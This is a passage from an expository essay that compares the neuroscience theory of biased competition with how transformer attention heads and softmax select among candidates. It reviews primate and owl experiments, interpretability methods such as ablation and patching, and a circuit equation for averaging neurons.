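# Biased competition in the brain and inhibition inside transformers

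## What biased competition claims, how a transformer selects, and how to compare them

Biased competition is a neuroscience theory of attention. It holds that objects in view weaken one another's responses in the brain, and that signals reflecting the current task favour one of them. Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, also select among alternatives, and some of their components lower the score of one alternative or steer other components away from it. The two kinds of selection look broadly similar, but it is harder to tell whether they work the same way. A small example of each helps in comparing them.

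In a typical experiment on biased competition, a monkey keeps its eyes on a point on a screen while an experimenter records from one neuron in its visual cortex. Two shapes appear inside the neuron's receptive field, the region of the visual field in which a stimulus changes that neuron's response. The neuron fires strongly when one of the shapes appears alone and hardly responds when the other does. Only one of the two matters for the monkey's reward. The neuron has a single firing rate, so that rate must reflect one shape, the other, or some blend. Much of the evidence for biased competition comes from recordings like these.

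In the second example, GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has to continue the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Both names are in the text, but the model can output only one of them next. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose sentences of this form because a simple rule solves them: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

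### The theory in six properties

*Neural Mechanisms of Selective Visual Attention* (Desimone and Duncan, 1995) starts from two basic facts about vision, that its capacity is limited and that it is selective. A person who must report several letters from a brief display has less capacity for each, but a person who must report only the black letters can largely ignore the white ones. Building on models from 1973 and 1984, Desimone and Duncan proposed that objects compete in parallel at several points between sensory input and movement, and that attention emerges from how this competition resolves. The standard explanation at the time was instead a mental spotlight that moves from place to place, spends about 50 milliseconds on each item and enhances whatever it lands on.

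Their paper ends with seven numbered conclusions. Desimone's 1998 paper, *Visual attention mediated by biased competition in extrastriate visual cortex*, restated the neural part of the theory as five tenets. For a comparison with transformers, the theory can be reduced to six properties.

1. Rivals share a limited resource. In Desimone and Duncan's account this is the receptive field. Receptive fields grow along the ventral stream, the chain of cortical areas that underlies object recognition: near the centre of gaze they span about 0.2 degrees in the first area, V1, then 3 degrees in V4, 6 in TEO and 25 in TE. A neuron with a wide field takes in many objects at once, and its response then carries less information about each. If a colour-sensitive neuron summed wavelength over its whole field, the same firing rate could come from one red object, two yellow ones or three green ones.

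2. The rivals suppress each other. The 1995 paper mostly speaks of competition in general. Desimone is more specific: the interactions between two stimuli are on average mutually suppressive, meaning that each weakens the response to the other. They are strongest when both stimuli activate cells in the same local region of cortex, which ties this property to the first.

3. Task signals bias the outcome. Some biases come from the stimulus itself, as when an object is bright, new or moving. A top-down bias comes from a short-term description of what the task requires, which Desimone and Duncan call the attentional template. It can specify a place, a colour, a shape or a combination of these. Desimone traces the template mainly to working memory in the prefrontal cortex, and calls this perhaps the most speculative of the five tenets.

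4. The loser's representation weakens. When the competition resolves, neurons respond less to the irrelevant object. A pure enhancement theory lacks this property, since there attention adds to the response to the chosen object and leaves the others as they were.

5. The result spreads across brain systems. Desimone and Duncan thought such coordination likely; Duncan, Humphreys and Ward (1997), in *Competitive brain activity in visual attention*, made it a principle. Units that respond to the same object in different systems support one another, so a win in one system tends to become a win in the rest. Suppose a display holds a red O on the left and a green X on the right. If red beats green in a system for colour, O gains on X in a system for shape, and left gains on right in a system for location.

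6. The contest takes time. Several objects at first evoke responses side by side, and the network then settles. Desimone and Duncan describe attention as "an emergent property of slow, competitive interactions".

A defender of the spotlight theory could easily accept the first and third properties. The others distinguish biased competition more clearly. Mutual suppression is the most demanding of these because each stimulus must suppress the response to the other. If only one stimulus did this, that would be inhibition but not competition in Desimone's sense.

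### Two histories of the word "attention"

The shared word "attention" is not evidence for the comparison, because the two fields came to it separately. In psychology, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Attention* describes early experiments in which Cherry played two streams of speech to listeners over headphones and had them repeat one aloud. It also notes that information theory influenced the research. Broadbent proposed in 1958 that a filter keeps unattended input out, and Treisman replied in 1964 that the filter only weakens it. In machine learning, Bahdanau and colleagues introduced attention in 2014 to let a translation network draw on different words of the source sentence, and Vaswani and colleagues built the transformer around it in 2017. Zhao, Xu and Gao (2024) compare the two traditions in *From Cognition to Computation* and observe that sharing the term has made their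 relationship ambiguous.

The word "competition" needs the same care, because it already carries assumptions in psychology before anyone applies it to a language model. Fernandez-Duque and Johnson argue in *Cause and Effect Theories of Attention* that metaphors define what psychologists take attention to be. In their account, attention is a cause that acts on processing in spotlight theories and a by-product of processing in competition theories, and biased competition is a hybrid of the two.

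### How a transformer selects

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a vector to each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at a position the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back. Because layers only add, information stays in the stream unless a later layer writes the negative of it.

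Attention heads are the components that copy information from one position to another. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each, and between the attention layers sit other layers, MLPs, that process each position on its own. Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to obtain a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The query represents what would be relevant at the current position, the key represents what a position offers for matching, and the value is the content that the head copies if the match is good. The head then computes

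$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The first expression scores every position $j$, up to and including the current one, by how well its key matches the query; $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The second is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one. The third sums the values, weighted by those shares, and multiplies the result by a matrix $W_O$ to produce the output $h_i$, which the head adds to the residual stream. Researchers say a head "attends to" a position when that position's share is large.

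The softmax turns scores of 2 and 1 into shares of 0.73 and 0.27. If the first score rises to 3, the shares become 0.88 and 0.12. The second position loses more than half of its share, even though its score, key and value have not changed.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a logit, or score, for every token in its vocabulary, and a second softmax turns these logits into probabilities. A candidate is any token, answer or interpretation that the model could select in a given context. The candidates in the example are "Mary" and "John". Wang and colleagues track the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other, which determines the ratio of the two probabilities. In a transformer, therefore, both a head's attention across positions and the output probabilities across tokens must sum to one.

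The architecture limits where the six properties could hold. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and do not read each other's output. An early head can affect a later one, but the later head cannot affect the earlier one within a single pass through the network, so two heads cannot suppress each other. Two candidates might still suppress each other, since one component could use evidence for "Mary" to weaken "John" while a different component used evidence for "John" to weaken "Mary".

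It is less obvious what the limited resource in a transformer would be. Zhao and colleagues argue that transformers have no capacity limit of the human kind, because with enough computing power they process the whole input in parallel. That is true of the input, but Elhage and colleagues point to a bottleneck inside the model. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the preceding layers outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by about a hundred to one, so components have to share those dimensions. The only way to find out whether rival candidates compete for them is to measure it.

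The query is the nearest counterpart to top-down bias, since it changes which position gains the larger share of attention. But the model computes the query from the same residual stream that carries the candidates. *From generative AI to the brain* (2025) notes that neuroscientists usually study how a top-down signal modulates early brain areas separately from how the brain generates that signal, whereas self-attention ties the two together.

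### Ablation and patching

To learn what a component contributes, researchers change it and measure the effect on the model's output. Ablation removes the component's own output. The crudest version sets it to zero. Wang and colleagues objected to this in principle because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the average one. They instead used the component's mean output over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This preserves the information that a name stands in a certain place but removes the information about which name repeats.

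Patching replaces a component's output with its output on another input. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the method as three runs. The researcher runs the model on one sentence, then on an altered sentence, and then repeats one of those runs with a single activation replaced by its counterpart from the other. If the logit difference changes, that activation carried something relevant. Wang and colleagues added a finer version, path patching, which alters what one head sends to chosen later components, such as the queries of certain heads, and leaves its other direct effects alone. This is useful here because a head can influence a candidate directly, through the logits, or indirectly, by changing where another head attends.

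*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field, treats such causal methods as the gold standard for locating a function inside a model, but they can still mislead. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reviews work in which the result depended on the replacement value, the metric and the set of inputs that supplied the replacement. Patching can also change behaviour by activating a normally dormant pathway, so a successful experiment can lead to a wrong explanation. An effect on the output shows that a component can matter, but showing how it matters in ordinary operation takes further experiments.

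### Three grades of match

A claim that transformers "have" biased competition could mean at least three things, and each needs different evidence.

The weakest kind of match is verbal, where two systems share only a description. Engineers call certain nickel-titanium alloys "shape-memory" metals because a bent wire returns to its earlier form when it warms up. A change in the crystal structure causes this, so studying the wire would not help explain how people recall a telephone number.

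In a formal match, the same equation describes both systems. The philosopher Mary Hesse called this a formal analogy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates it with a swinging pendulum and an oscillating electric circuit. For small swings the pendulum's angle obeys $\ddot{\theta} = -(g/l)\,\theta$, and the charge in a circuit without resistance obeys $\ddot{q} = -q/(LC)$, so the same solution works for both once the symbols are changed. The parts of the two systems correspond less well. The circuit's frequency depends on two replaceable components, an inductor ($L$) and a capacitor ($C$). The pendulum's frequency depends on the length of its string, $l$, and the strength of gravity, $g$, which is not part of the pendulum.

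A mechanistic match requires that corresponding parts respond alike to corresponding interventions, a standard that draws on philosophical accounts of mechanisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition of a mechanism as parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon. James Woodward's stricter account adds that an experimenter could change the behaviour of each part independently, and that the model must show how the overall output would vary as a result. A scale-model car in a wind tunnel comes close to this standard. An engineer who fits a spoiler to the scale model and sees the drag change can expect a related change on the real car, because air flows around the same shape in both. Responses can be alike without being equal. A ship does not meet a hundred times the water resistance of its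 1:100 model, so engineers have to work out the conversion.

Carl Craver proposed a test for whether something is a working part of a mechanism: changing the part should change the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole should change the part. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* reports Baumgartner and Casini's objection that nobody can manipulate a part and the whole containing it independently. *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited* answers by recasting the test as a rule about evidence, under which researchers match experiments that change the part with experiments that change the behaviour of the whole. This weaker version, which requires paired experiments but leaves the metaphysical question unresolved, is enough for comparing a brain with a model.

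None of this requires the two systems to be made of the same material. Neuroscientists often use David Marr's three levels of analysis, which separate the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies these levels to both brains and transformers. A mechanistic match between cortex and a transformer would concern how the procedure is organised, so neurons and matrix multiplications could in principle qualify, perhaps even under different equations. *Pyramidal Columns Acting as Attention Heads* (2026) examines whether cortical circuits could realise the functional organisation of an attention head without its standard mathematics. The grades are therefore not a strict hierarchy, since a mechanistic match need not include an exact formal one.

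Choosing which parts to compare is also difficult. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that procedure and implementation are hard to separate in neural networks, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) warns that heads and neurons often do not correspond to meaningful functions. The right counterpart of a population of biological neurons might be a group of heads or a direction in the residual stream.

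The grades of match require very different evidence for mutual suppression. Saying that "Mary" and "John" compete to be the next word is a verbal match. A formal match would need one equation that fits both the model's shares and the firing rates of cortical neurons. For a mechanistic match, weakening the model's internal representation of "John" while leaving the evidence for "Mary" untouched would have to strengthen the representation of "Mary", and the same would have to hold with the names exchanged. The corresponding test in the monkey is to remove one shape from the screen and see whether the response to the other recovers. A higher probability for "Mary" would not be enough, because the final softmax produces that whenever the logit for "John" falls and the other logits stay the same.

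## Evidence from the brain: paired stimuli, stimulation and inactivation

The experiment with two shapes in one receptive field goes back to *Selective attention gates visual processing in the extrastriate cortex* (1985), in which Moran and Desimone trained monkeys to attend to stimuli at one location and ignore those at another. They recorded from single neurons in V1, in V4 and in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), at the far end of the ventral stream. For each neuron they picked a "good" stimulus that drove it strongly and a "poor" one that hardly drove it. When both lay inside the receptive field of a V4 or IT neuron, the neuron fired strongly if the monkey attended to the good stimulus and much more weakly if it attended to the poor one, although the screen looked the same in both cases. Attention had no effect on neurons in V1, where receptive fields are so small that two stimuli seldom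 share one.

Moran and Desimone described the effect as "almost as if the receptive field has contracted around the attended stimulus". Sereno (1990), in *Commentary on Moran and Desimone's 'spotlight in V4'*, noted that researchers often cited the paper as neural evidence for the spotlight theory, but argued that its results were ambiguous. The results do count against the simplest filter, which would weaken the response to an ignored stimulus wherever the attended one was. Moran and Desimone found the effect in V4 only when both stimuli shared a receptive field, which suggests that the stimuli interact. But the monkey was always attending to one location or the other, so the experiment could not show how the stimuli affected each other without attention.

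### Searching for a remembered picture

In *A neural basis for visual search in inferior temporal cortex*, Chelazzi, Miller and colleagues (1993) had monkeys search for an object. A picture appeared at the centre of gaze, and the screen then went blank for 1.5 or 3 seconds. An array of one to five pictures then appeared away from the centre, and the monkey earned a reward for moving its eyes to the one that matched the first picture. The match could appear at any of the locations, so the monkey had to find it by its appearance.

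Desimone reviewed the average responses of 88 IT neurons in this task. During the blank delay, the neurons fired faster when the monkey was waiting for their good stimulus than when it was waiting for their poor one. The difference disappeared in control blocks that used the same pictures without a search, so it was not just an after-effect of seeing the cue. One would expect this kind of activity from an attentional template.

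When the array came on, the neurons at first responded equally well whichever picture was the target. About 170 milliseconds later, their responses began to depend on the target. Firing stayed high until the eyes moved if the target was the good stimulus, but if it was the poor one, the response to the good stimulus fell sharply over roughly 100 milliseconds, starting at least 100 milliseconds before the eye movement.

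Some arrays contained no target, which gave a baseline that the 1985 experiment lacked. In these arrays, the response to a good and a poor picture together fell between the responses to each alone. When the good picture was the target, the poor one no longer suppressed the response, which rose to about the level for the good picture alone. When the poor picture was the target, the response fell almost to the level for the poor picture alone, a drop that pure enhancement of the target cannot explain.

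These results held when the two pictures were in the same half of the visual field. When they lay on opposite sides of the vertical midline, the picture on the side opposite the recorded hemisphere dominated the response, and the choice of target hardly changed this. Desimone's explanation is that connections crossing between the hemispheres are at a great competitive disadvantage. IT receptive fields usually span both sides, so sharing a receptive field is not enough for two stimuli to compete on similar terms. The connections that carry their inputs must also be similar enough in strength.

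### What one stimulus does to the response to another

Reynolds, Chelazzi and Desimone (1999), in *Competitive Mechanisms Subserve Attention in Macaque Areas V2 and V4*, measured the interaction much more systematically. Their stimuli were 16 bars, made from four orientations and four colours. In the first experiment a monkey only had to keep its eyes on a central point while they recorded from 18 V4 neurons. One bar, the reference, stayed the same throughout a session, and a second bar, the probe, varied. One typical neuron fired at 11.8 spikes per second to its reference, a vertical green bar. Three of its probes gave these results:

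| Probe | Probe alone (spikes per second) | Probe and reference together |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical yellow bar | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| Tilted blue bar | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Tilted green bar | 17.8 | 13.8 |

Across all 16 probes, the neuron's response to a pair was close to a weighted average of its responses to the two stimuli alone, with 67% of the weight on the probe. It clearly did not add the two responses, since its rate with the yellow bar was a third of the sum, which would have been about 16 spikes per second. The weights differed between neurons and did not simply follow the strength of each response. This neuron gave the probe more weight even though it responded more strongly to the reference than to 13 of the 16 probes.

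Adding a probe significantly changed the response in 83 of the pairs that Reynolds and colleagues tested, and in 71 of these the response moved towards what the probe evoked alone. But in 48 of the 83, the response increased, which does not fit well with the phrase "mutual suppression". In a neuron that averages, the poor stimulus lowers the firing rate and the good one raises it, so the two do not suppress each other within that neuron. The suppression is mutual only across neurons with opposite preferences. For example, adding a yellow bar weakens the response of neurons that prefer green, and adding a green bar does the same to neurons that prefer yellow. Experimenters who record one neuron at a time have to infer this by combining recordings from many cells.

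The second experiment tested the effect of attention. Reynolds and colleagues recorded from 86 neurons in V2 and 72 in V4 while three monkeys watched a cued location for a diamond-shaped target. When the monkeys attended to the other side of the screen, the two bars inside the receptive field had roughly equal influence on the neuron's response. When they attended to one of the bars, the response moved closer to the neuron's response to that bar alone. Among V4 pairs that showed a significant effect, the probe had 83% of the weight when the monkeys attended to it and 21% when they attended to the reference. The corresponding figures in V2 were 69% and 24%.

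These percentages overstate the typical effect because they come only from the pairs that met the criterion, which were fewer than half. Across all pairs in V4, the probe's weight moved between 74% and 34%. Ignoring a stimulus usually reduces its influence in these areas but seldom eliminates it. In about a quarter of the pairs in each area, the two bars interacted but attending to the reference made no measurable difference.

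Reynolds and colleagues also fitted a small circuit equation to the data, but warned that it did not identify the real wiring. The inhibition might arrive with the incoming signals or pass between neighbouring neurons. The bias might work by strengthening excitation or by synchronising the neurons that respond to the attended stimulus. *Gamma-band synchronization between neurons in the visual cortex* (2025) tested the role of synchrony. The experimenters placed two stimuli inside one V4 receptive field and electrically stimulated V2 neurons that responded to one of them. The extra spikes reached V4 at random moments in its gamma rhythm, a fast oscillation in local activity. The experimenters concluded that gamma synchronisation is causal for effective processing and behaviour, which supports the synchrony account without excluding stronger excitation.

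The receptive field may also be a less exact boundary than the theory suggests. *Attention operates uniformly throughout the classical receptive field and the surround* (2016) reports the result in its title, based on 728 V4 neurons in two monkeys. The surround is the zone around the classical receptive field, where a stimulus mainly alters the neuron's response to other stimuli. The limited resource might then be a wider pool of neurons that influence one another, with competition strongest within the receptive field.

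### Simultaneous pictures in the human brain

Kastner, De Weerd and colleagues (1998), in *Mechanisms of directed attention in the human extrastriate cortex*, used functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity, to look for the same suppression in people. Volunteers kept their eyes on a central point while four complex pictures appeared in one quarter of the visual field, either one after another for 250 milliseconds each or all together for 250 milliseconds. Each location showed a picture for the same total time in both conditions, so the total responses should have been similar if the pictures did not interact.

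Four pictures shown together produced weaker responses than the same pictures shown one at a time. The difference was small in V1 and grew towards V4 and TEO, as receptive fields got larger. When volunteers attended to the location of one picture, the response increased in both conditions, but it increased more when the pictures appeared together. Attention seemed to counteract the suppression as well as strengthening responses generally.

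However, a scanner measures thousands of neurons at once, and the weaker response to simultaneous pictures has another explanation. Kupers, Kim and Grill-Spector (2024), in *Rethinking simultaneous suppression in visual cortex*, reproduced it with a model in which populations of neurons sum their input over space and time with diminishing returns. In this model, four pictures shown together produce a smaller response than the total for the same four shown in turn, even if the response to one picture doesn't inhibit the response to another. On their own, the imaging results are therefore good evidence for a limit on what large receptive fields can represent, but weaker evidence for competition between objects.

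More recent work in humans links attention to suppression from a stimulus's surroundings. Kınıklıoğlu and Boyaci (2025), in *hMT+ activity predicts the effect of spatial attention on surround suppression*, showed people a drifting pattern inside a larger one and had them attend either to the centre alone or to both. Activity in hMT+, a motion area, predicted how much the suppression differed between the two conditions.

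### Producing the bias artificially

Recordings show that attention and firing rates change together, but they don't show which brain areas supply the bias. In *Selective gating of visual signals by microstimulation of frontal cortex*, Moore and Armstrong (2003) supplied a bias themselves by stimulating the frontal eye field, a region of prefrontal cortex where a strong enough current moves the eyes to a particular place. They used a current too weak to move the eyes while recording from V4.

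Stimulating a site made V4 neurons respond more strongly to a visual stimulus when their receptive fields covered the location that the site represented. The size of the increase depended on how well the visual stimulus drove the neuron and whether a competing stimulus was present elsewhere. Stimulating a site that represented a different location could suppress the V4 response. These experimentally induced changes are close to the pattern that biased competition predicts.

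Removing the signal has the opposite effect. In *Comparing frontal eye field and superior colliculus contributions to covert spatial attention*, Bollimunta, Bogadhi and Krauzlis (2018) found that temporarily inactivating the frontal eye field could impair monkeys' detection of a change in motion, even though the task required no eye movement. Gregoriou and colleagues reported in 2014 that damage to the prefrontal cortex reduced the effects of attention in V4 but did not abolish them. The prefrontal cortex is therefore a source of bias, but probably not the only one. The review *Visual attention* describes several parts of the visual system that integrate information and direct attention.

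These experiments mostly concern attention to places, whereas the template in a search task specifies a shape or colour. There is less evidence about where the template signal comes from. In an older experiment that Desimone cites, cooling a small part of prefrontal cortex made the activity of IT neurons during a delay less selective. This is consistent with a template signal from prefrontal cortex, but cooling gave much less control over that signal than Moore and Armstrong had over spatial bias.

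### An identified circuit in the owl

The clearest evidence on the wiring behind mutual suppression comes from barn owls. The owl's optic tectum, the counterpart of a mammal's superior colliculus, contains a map of space, and a strong sight or sound at one location suppresses responses to stimuli at others. In *A shared inhibitory circuit for both exogenous and endogenous control of stimulus selection*, Mysore and Knudsen (2013) traced this suppression to a small group of inhibitory neurons called the Imc. Each Imc neuron receives input from a limited part of the map and inhibits much of the rest.

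When Mysore and Knudsen silenced a patch of the Imc with a drug, a competing stimulus no longer suppressed the tectal response to the first stimulus. The same treatment abolished the competitive effects of signals from the owl's forebrain. One circuit therefore carries both kinds of influence the theory describes, those from the stimulus and those from inside the animal.

Suppression across the map could still run mainly from the stronger stimulus to the weaker one. In 2012 Mysore and Knudsen used a computer model to argue that the inhibitory neurons should also inhibit each other. In such a circuit, strengthening one stimulus weakens the inhibition produced by the other, so the circuit responds to their relative strength. In 2014 Goddard and colleagues found long-range inhibitory connections between inhibitory neurons in slices of chicken midbrain.

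This comes closer to a mechanistic account of mutual suppression than any of the cortical recordings do. The experimenters identified the inhibitory neurons and switched them off, and the suppression disappeared. But the birds were not performing an attention task, and nobody has shown that V4 or IT uses the same arrangement. For comparing a transformer's components with those of biased competition, the bird midbrain provides a much better wiring diagram than the cortex, which the theory was originally about.

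### Attention fails while visual cortex looks normal

Research on the superior colliculus in mammals poses one of the main difficulties for the cortical theory. *Superior Colliculus and Visual Spatial Attention* (Krauzlis, Lovejoy and Zénon, 2013) reviews an experiment in which monkeys had to follow a moving target with their eyes and ignore a moving distractor. Injecting a drug that silenced part of the colliculus cut correct choices from 66% to 15% when the target began in the affected part of the visual field. When the distractor began there instead, correct choices rose from 71% to 96%.

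The impairment does not depend on moving the eyes. Lovejoy and Krauzlis, in *Inactivation of primate superior colliculus* (2009), trained monkeys to attend covertly to a cued patch of moving dots and ignore another. After inactivation, the monkeys tended to ignore the cued patch if it lay in the affected part of the visual field. They still tried to judge the motion, but based their answers on the other patch. Weak electrical stimulation of the colliculus has roughly the opposite effect, and can improve detection at the corresponding location as much as a cue does.

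Weakening either rival thus favours the other, which is consistent with competition but does not establish that the two representations suppress each other. The monkey has to choose one of two targets, so anything that makes it choose one less often makes it choose the other more often. Inferences from a language model's output probabilities have the same problem, because the final softmax makes them sum to one.

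Zénon and Krauzlis (2012), in *Attention deficits without cortical neuronal deficits*, recorded from MT and MST, two areas of visual cortex that respond to motion. Inactivating the colliculus made the monkeys much worse at the task, but attention still changed the firing of MT and MST neurons about as much as before. Competition that favors the right stimulus in these areas is evidently not enough for the animal to act on that stimulus.

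Defenders of biased competition can reply that stimuli probably compete at every level from sensation to response, as Desimone had in effect already said. Competition could therefore proceed normally in MT and fail at a later stage. Without more detail, this reply can't be tested, because the failure could always have occurred in an area no one recorded from. It becomes testable once someone finds an area where inactivating the colliculus does reduce the effect of attention.

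Bogadhi, Katz and colleagues (2019), in *Midbrain activity supports high-level visual properties in primate temporal cortex*, found that the effect of attention in the floor of the superior temporal sulcus, a later stage of visual processing, depends partly on the superior colliculus. In some blocks, two monkeys watched for a motion change in either of two patches. In others, they ignored the patches and watched the fixation point. Attention changed firing in this area about twice as strongly as it does in MT and MST, and inactivating the colliculus reduced this effect by 45.9%.

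The colliculus may do more in that region than bias competition between stimuli. Bogadhi and colleagues also showed the monkeys pictures of objects unrelated to any task. Before inactivation, 92 of 303 neurons responded selectively to at least one object, and during inactivation only 51 of 285 did. The loss of attentional modulation could therefore be part of a wider change in how these neurons respond to objects.

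Two recent conference reports extend the result to the frontal eye field. Katz and Krauzlis (2025), in *Effects of inactivating primate superior colliculus on frontal eye field neurons*, found that inactivation reduced attentional modulation there in two macaques. Folkert, Katz and Krauzlis (2026), in *Attention-related LFP power in macaque FEF and fSTS*, measured local field potentials, which reflect the combined electrical activity around an electrode. Inactivation reduced the effect of attention on these potentials by about half in the frontal eye field but barely changed it in the temporal region, although it strongly affected the firing of individual neurons there. The colliculus apparently influences the two regions differently, so it is unlikely to send one uniform bias signal.

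The frontal eye field, which can bias V4, itself depends on the colliculus, so it is hard to separate the source of the bias from the areas where stimuli compete. In the 2025 and 2026 studies, the patches lay on opposite sides of the fixation point, with one inside the recorded neurons' response fields, and the monkeys attended either to both patches or to neither. This comparison measures how much attention raises activity, not how two stimuli in one receptive field suppress each other. Therefore, neither the preserved effects in MT nor the reduced effects elsewhere directly test the theory's central claim.

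Results from mice conflict more directly with the idea that attention suppresses the response to the losing stimulus. Wang, Herman and Krauzlis (2022), in *Neuronal modulation in the mouse superior colliculus during covert visual selective attention*, found that a spatial cue increased activity at the cued location but did not suppress it at the uncued one, just as the pure enhancement theory predicts. Suppression may appear only when stimuli are close enough to share neurons, or the mouse colliculus may work differently from monkey cortex. Either way, attention does not always weaken the response to the losing stimulus.

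### Neurons that alternate

The finding that neurons average two stimuli is ambiguous. If a neuron fires 10 times for one stimulus and 30 times for another, a mean of 20 for the pair could result from firing about 20 times on every trial, or from firing 10 times on half of the trials and 30 times on the rest. Most of the classic studies averaged over many trials, which makes the two cases look identical.

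*Single neurons may encode simultaneous stimuli by switching between activity patterns* (Caruso, Mohl and colleagues, 2018), from Jennifer Groh's laboratory, tested whether neurons average their responses to two simultaneous stimuli or switch between them. Two monkeys heard either one sound or two simultaneous sounds from different places and looked towards each sound they heard. The researchers recorded from 166 neurons in the inferior colliculus, a midbrain area that processes sound. The monkeys could report both locations, so their brains must have kept information about both sounds, which a steady average in every neuron would have lost.

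For each pair of sounds, Caruso and colleagues tested whether the spike counts on two-sound trials looked like a mixture of the two single-sound patterns or like one intermediate rate. Of 363 suitable cases, 72 had a clear result. Fifty of these (69%) were mixtures, in which the neuron responded as it did to one sound alone on some trials and as it did to the other sound alone on the rest. Another 18 (25%) had an intermediate rate over the whole trial, but some of those neurons appeared to switch within the trial. The researchers also reanalysed recordings from 105 neurons in a face-selective area of IT, made with two visual stimuli in the receptive field, and found at least as much evidence of fluctuation.

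Other studies have found similar behaviour in several visual areas. *Neurons in Primate Visual Cortex Alternate between Responses to Multiple Stimuli* (2016) had already reported that switching described the responses of MT neurons better than averaging. *Coordinated multiplexing of information about separate objects in visual cortex* (2022) found fluctuations in V1, but only when the two stimuli formed separate objects. The sign of the correlation between two neurons' trial-to-trial variations depended on whether they preferred the same object or different ones. *Multiple objects evoke fluctuating responses in several regions of the visual pathway* (2024) looked for fluctuations in more areas.

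Some neurons may still average their responses to the two stimuli. In the 2018 sound experiment, some did seem to hold a steady intermediate rate, and four-fifths of the cases did not reach the threshold for a clear answer. The method also detects slow switching more easily than fast switching. The weighted averages that Reynolds and colleagues measured still accurately describe mean firing rates, but the rates on single trials may be quite different.

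Alternation fits competition better than it fits averaging. Caruso and colleagues point out that, under a strong form of biased competition, a neuron should respond as if only the attended stimulus were present, so its firing would fluctuate if attention moved from one sound to the other. They did not measure whether attention moved, so this explanation remains a possibility. In one monkey, however, the neurons' activity predicted which sound the animal would look at first.

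If many neurons alternate, the loser of a contest is suppressed briefly and may win the next one. The averaging result is the neuroscience finding that most resembles a transformer, because an attention head outputs a weighted sum of values. A neuron that switches between two patterns has the same average output over many trials as a neuron that averages them, but it responds differently from that neuron on each trial.

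### How well the evidence supports the six properties

The evidence is strongest for the shared resource and for top-down bias. In V4 and IT, attention has its largest effects when competing stimuli drive the same neurons. Human imaging results fit this pattern but cannot establish its cause. Experimenters have produced a spatial bias by stimulation and reduced it by inactivation. The evidence for the source of a template for shape or colour is less direct, because researchers infer it mainly from activity during delays.

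Mutual suppression is well supported as a description of neural populations in visual cortex. The inhibitory connections that would produce it there are still inferred, and the bird midbrain is the best guide to them. In V4 and IT, the response to the losing stimulus clearly weakens when both stimuli fall in the same receptive field, though usually only in part and perhaps only temporarily. The results from mice are a good reason not to extend this to every brain area.

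How long the competition lasts depends on the task. In visual search, responses diverged about 170 milliseconds after the array appeared. But Desimone also describes a study of V4 in which the monkey knew the relevant location in advance, and attention affected the response from its start, about 50 milliseconds after the stimulus. A bias already in place can evidently resolve the competition early, so only some kinds of attentional selection involve slow competition.

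Duncan and colleagues' proposal that an object that wins in one brain system also gains in the others has the least direct support. Many areas show effects of attention, and inactivation experiments show that these effects in one area can depend on activity in another. Herman, Arcizet and Krauzlis (2020), in *Attention-related modulation of caudate neurons depends on superior colliculus activity*, found such a dependence in the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain that also helps control movement. This is weaker than showing that a win spreads between systems. To test that, researchers would need to bias the competition towards an object in one system, such as the one for colour, and see whether the same object then gains in the systems for shape and location.

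## The equations compared: cortical competition and softmax attention

In the 1999 recordings, a V4 neuron's response to two bars shown together was roughly a weighted average of its responses to each bar alone. An attention head's output is also a weighted average, in this case of value vectors. Weighted averages are common, so this similarity alone is not very informative. The equations allow a more informative comparison of where the weights come from, how a bias changes them and what happens when a competing input is removed.

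### A circuit that averages

Reynolds and colleagues modelled a single recorded neuron that receives input from two populations of neurons, one for each stimulus. Each population excites the neuron directly and also inhibits it through intermediate cells. Let $x_i$ be the activity of population $i$, and let $w_i^+$ and $w_i^-$ be the strengths of its excitatory and inhibitory connections. The neuron's total excitation and inhibition are

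$$E = w_1^+x_1 + w_2^+x_2, \qquad I = w_1^-x_1 + w_2^-x_2,$$

and its firing rate $y$ changes according to

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = (B-y)E - yI - Ay .$$

Excitation pushes the rate towards its maximum, $B$, while inhibition and passive decay, $A$, pull it towards zero. Grossberg introduced this equation in 1973 to show how a network could stay sensitive to weak inputs without saturating under strong ones.

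At the steady state the rate no longer changes, so $BE = y(E+I+A)$ and

$$y = \frac{BE}{E+I+A}.$$

Now suppose that the decay is negligible and that each population has an activity of 1 when its stimulus is on the screen. Write $W_i = w_i^+ + w_i^-$ for the total strength of a population's connections. Stimulus $i$ alone then produces the response $y_i = Bw_i^+/W_i$, which means that $Bw_i^+ = W_iy_i$. Substituting this into the formula for both stimuli together gives

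$$y_{\text{pair}} = \frac{B(w_1^+ + w_2^+)}{W_1+W_2} = \frac{W_1y_1 + W_2y_2}{W_1+W_2}.$$

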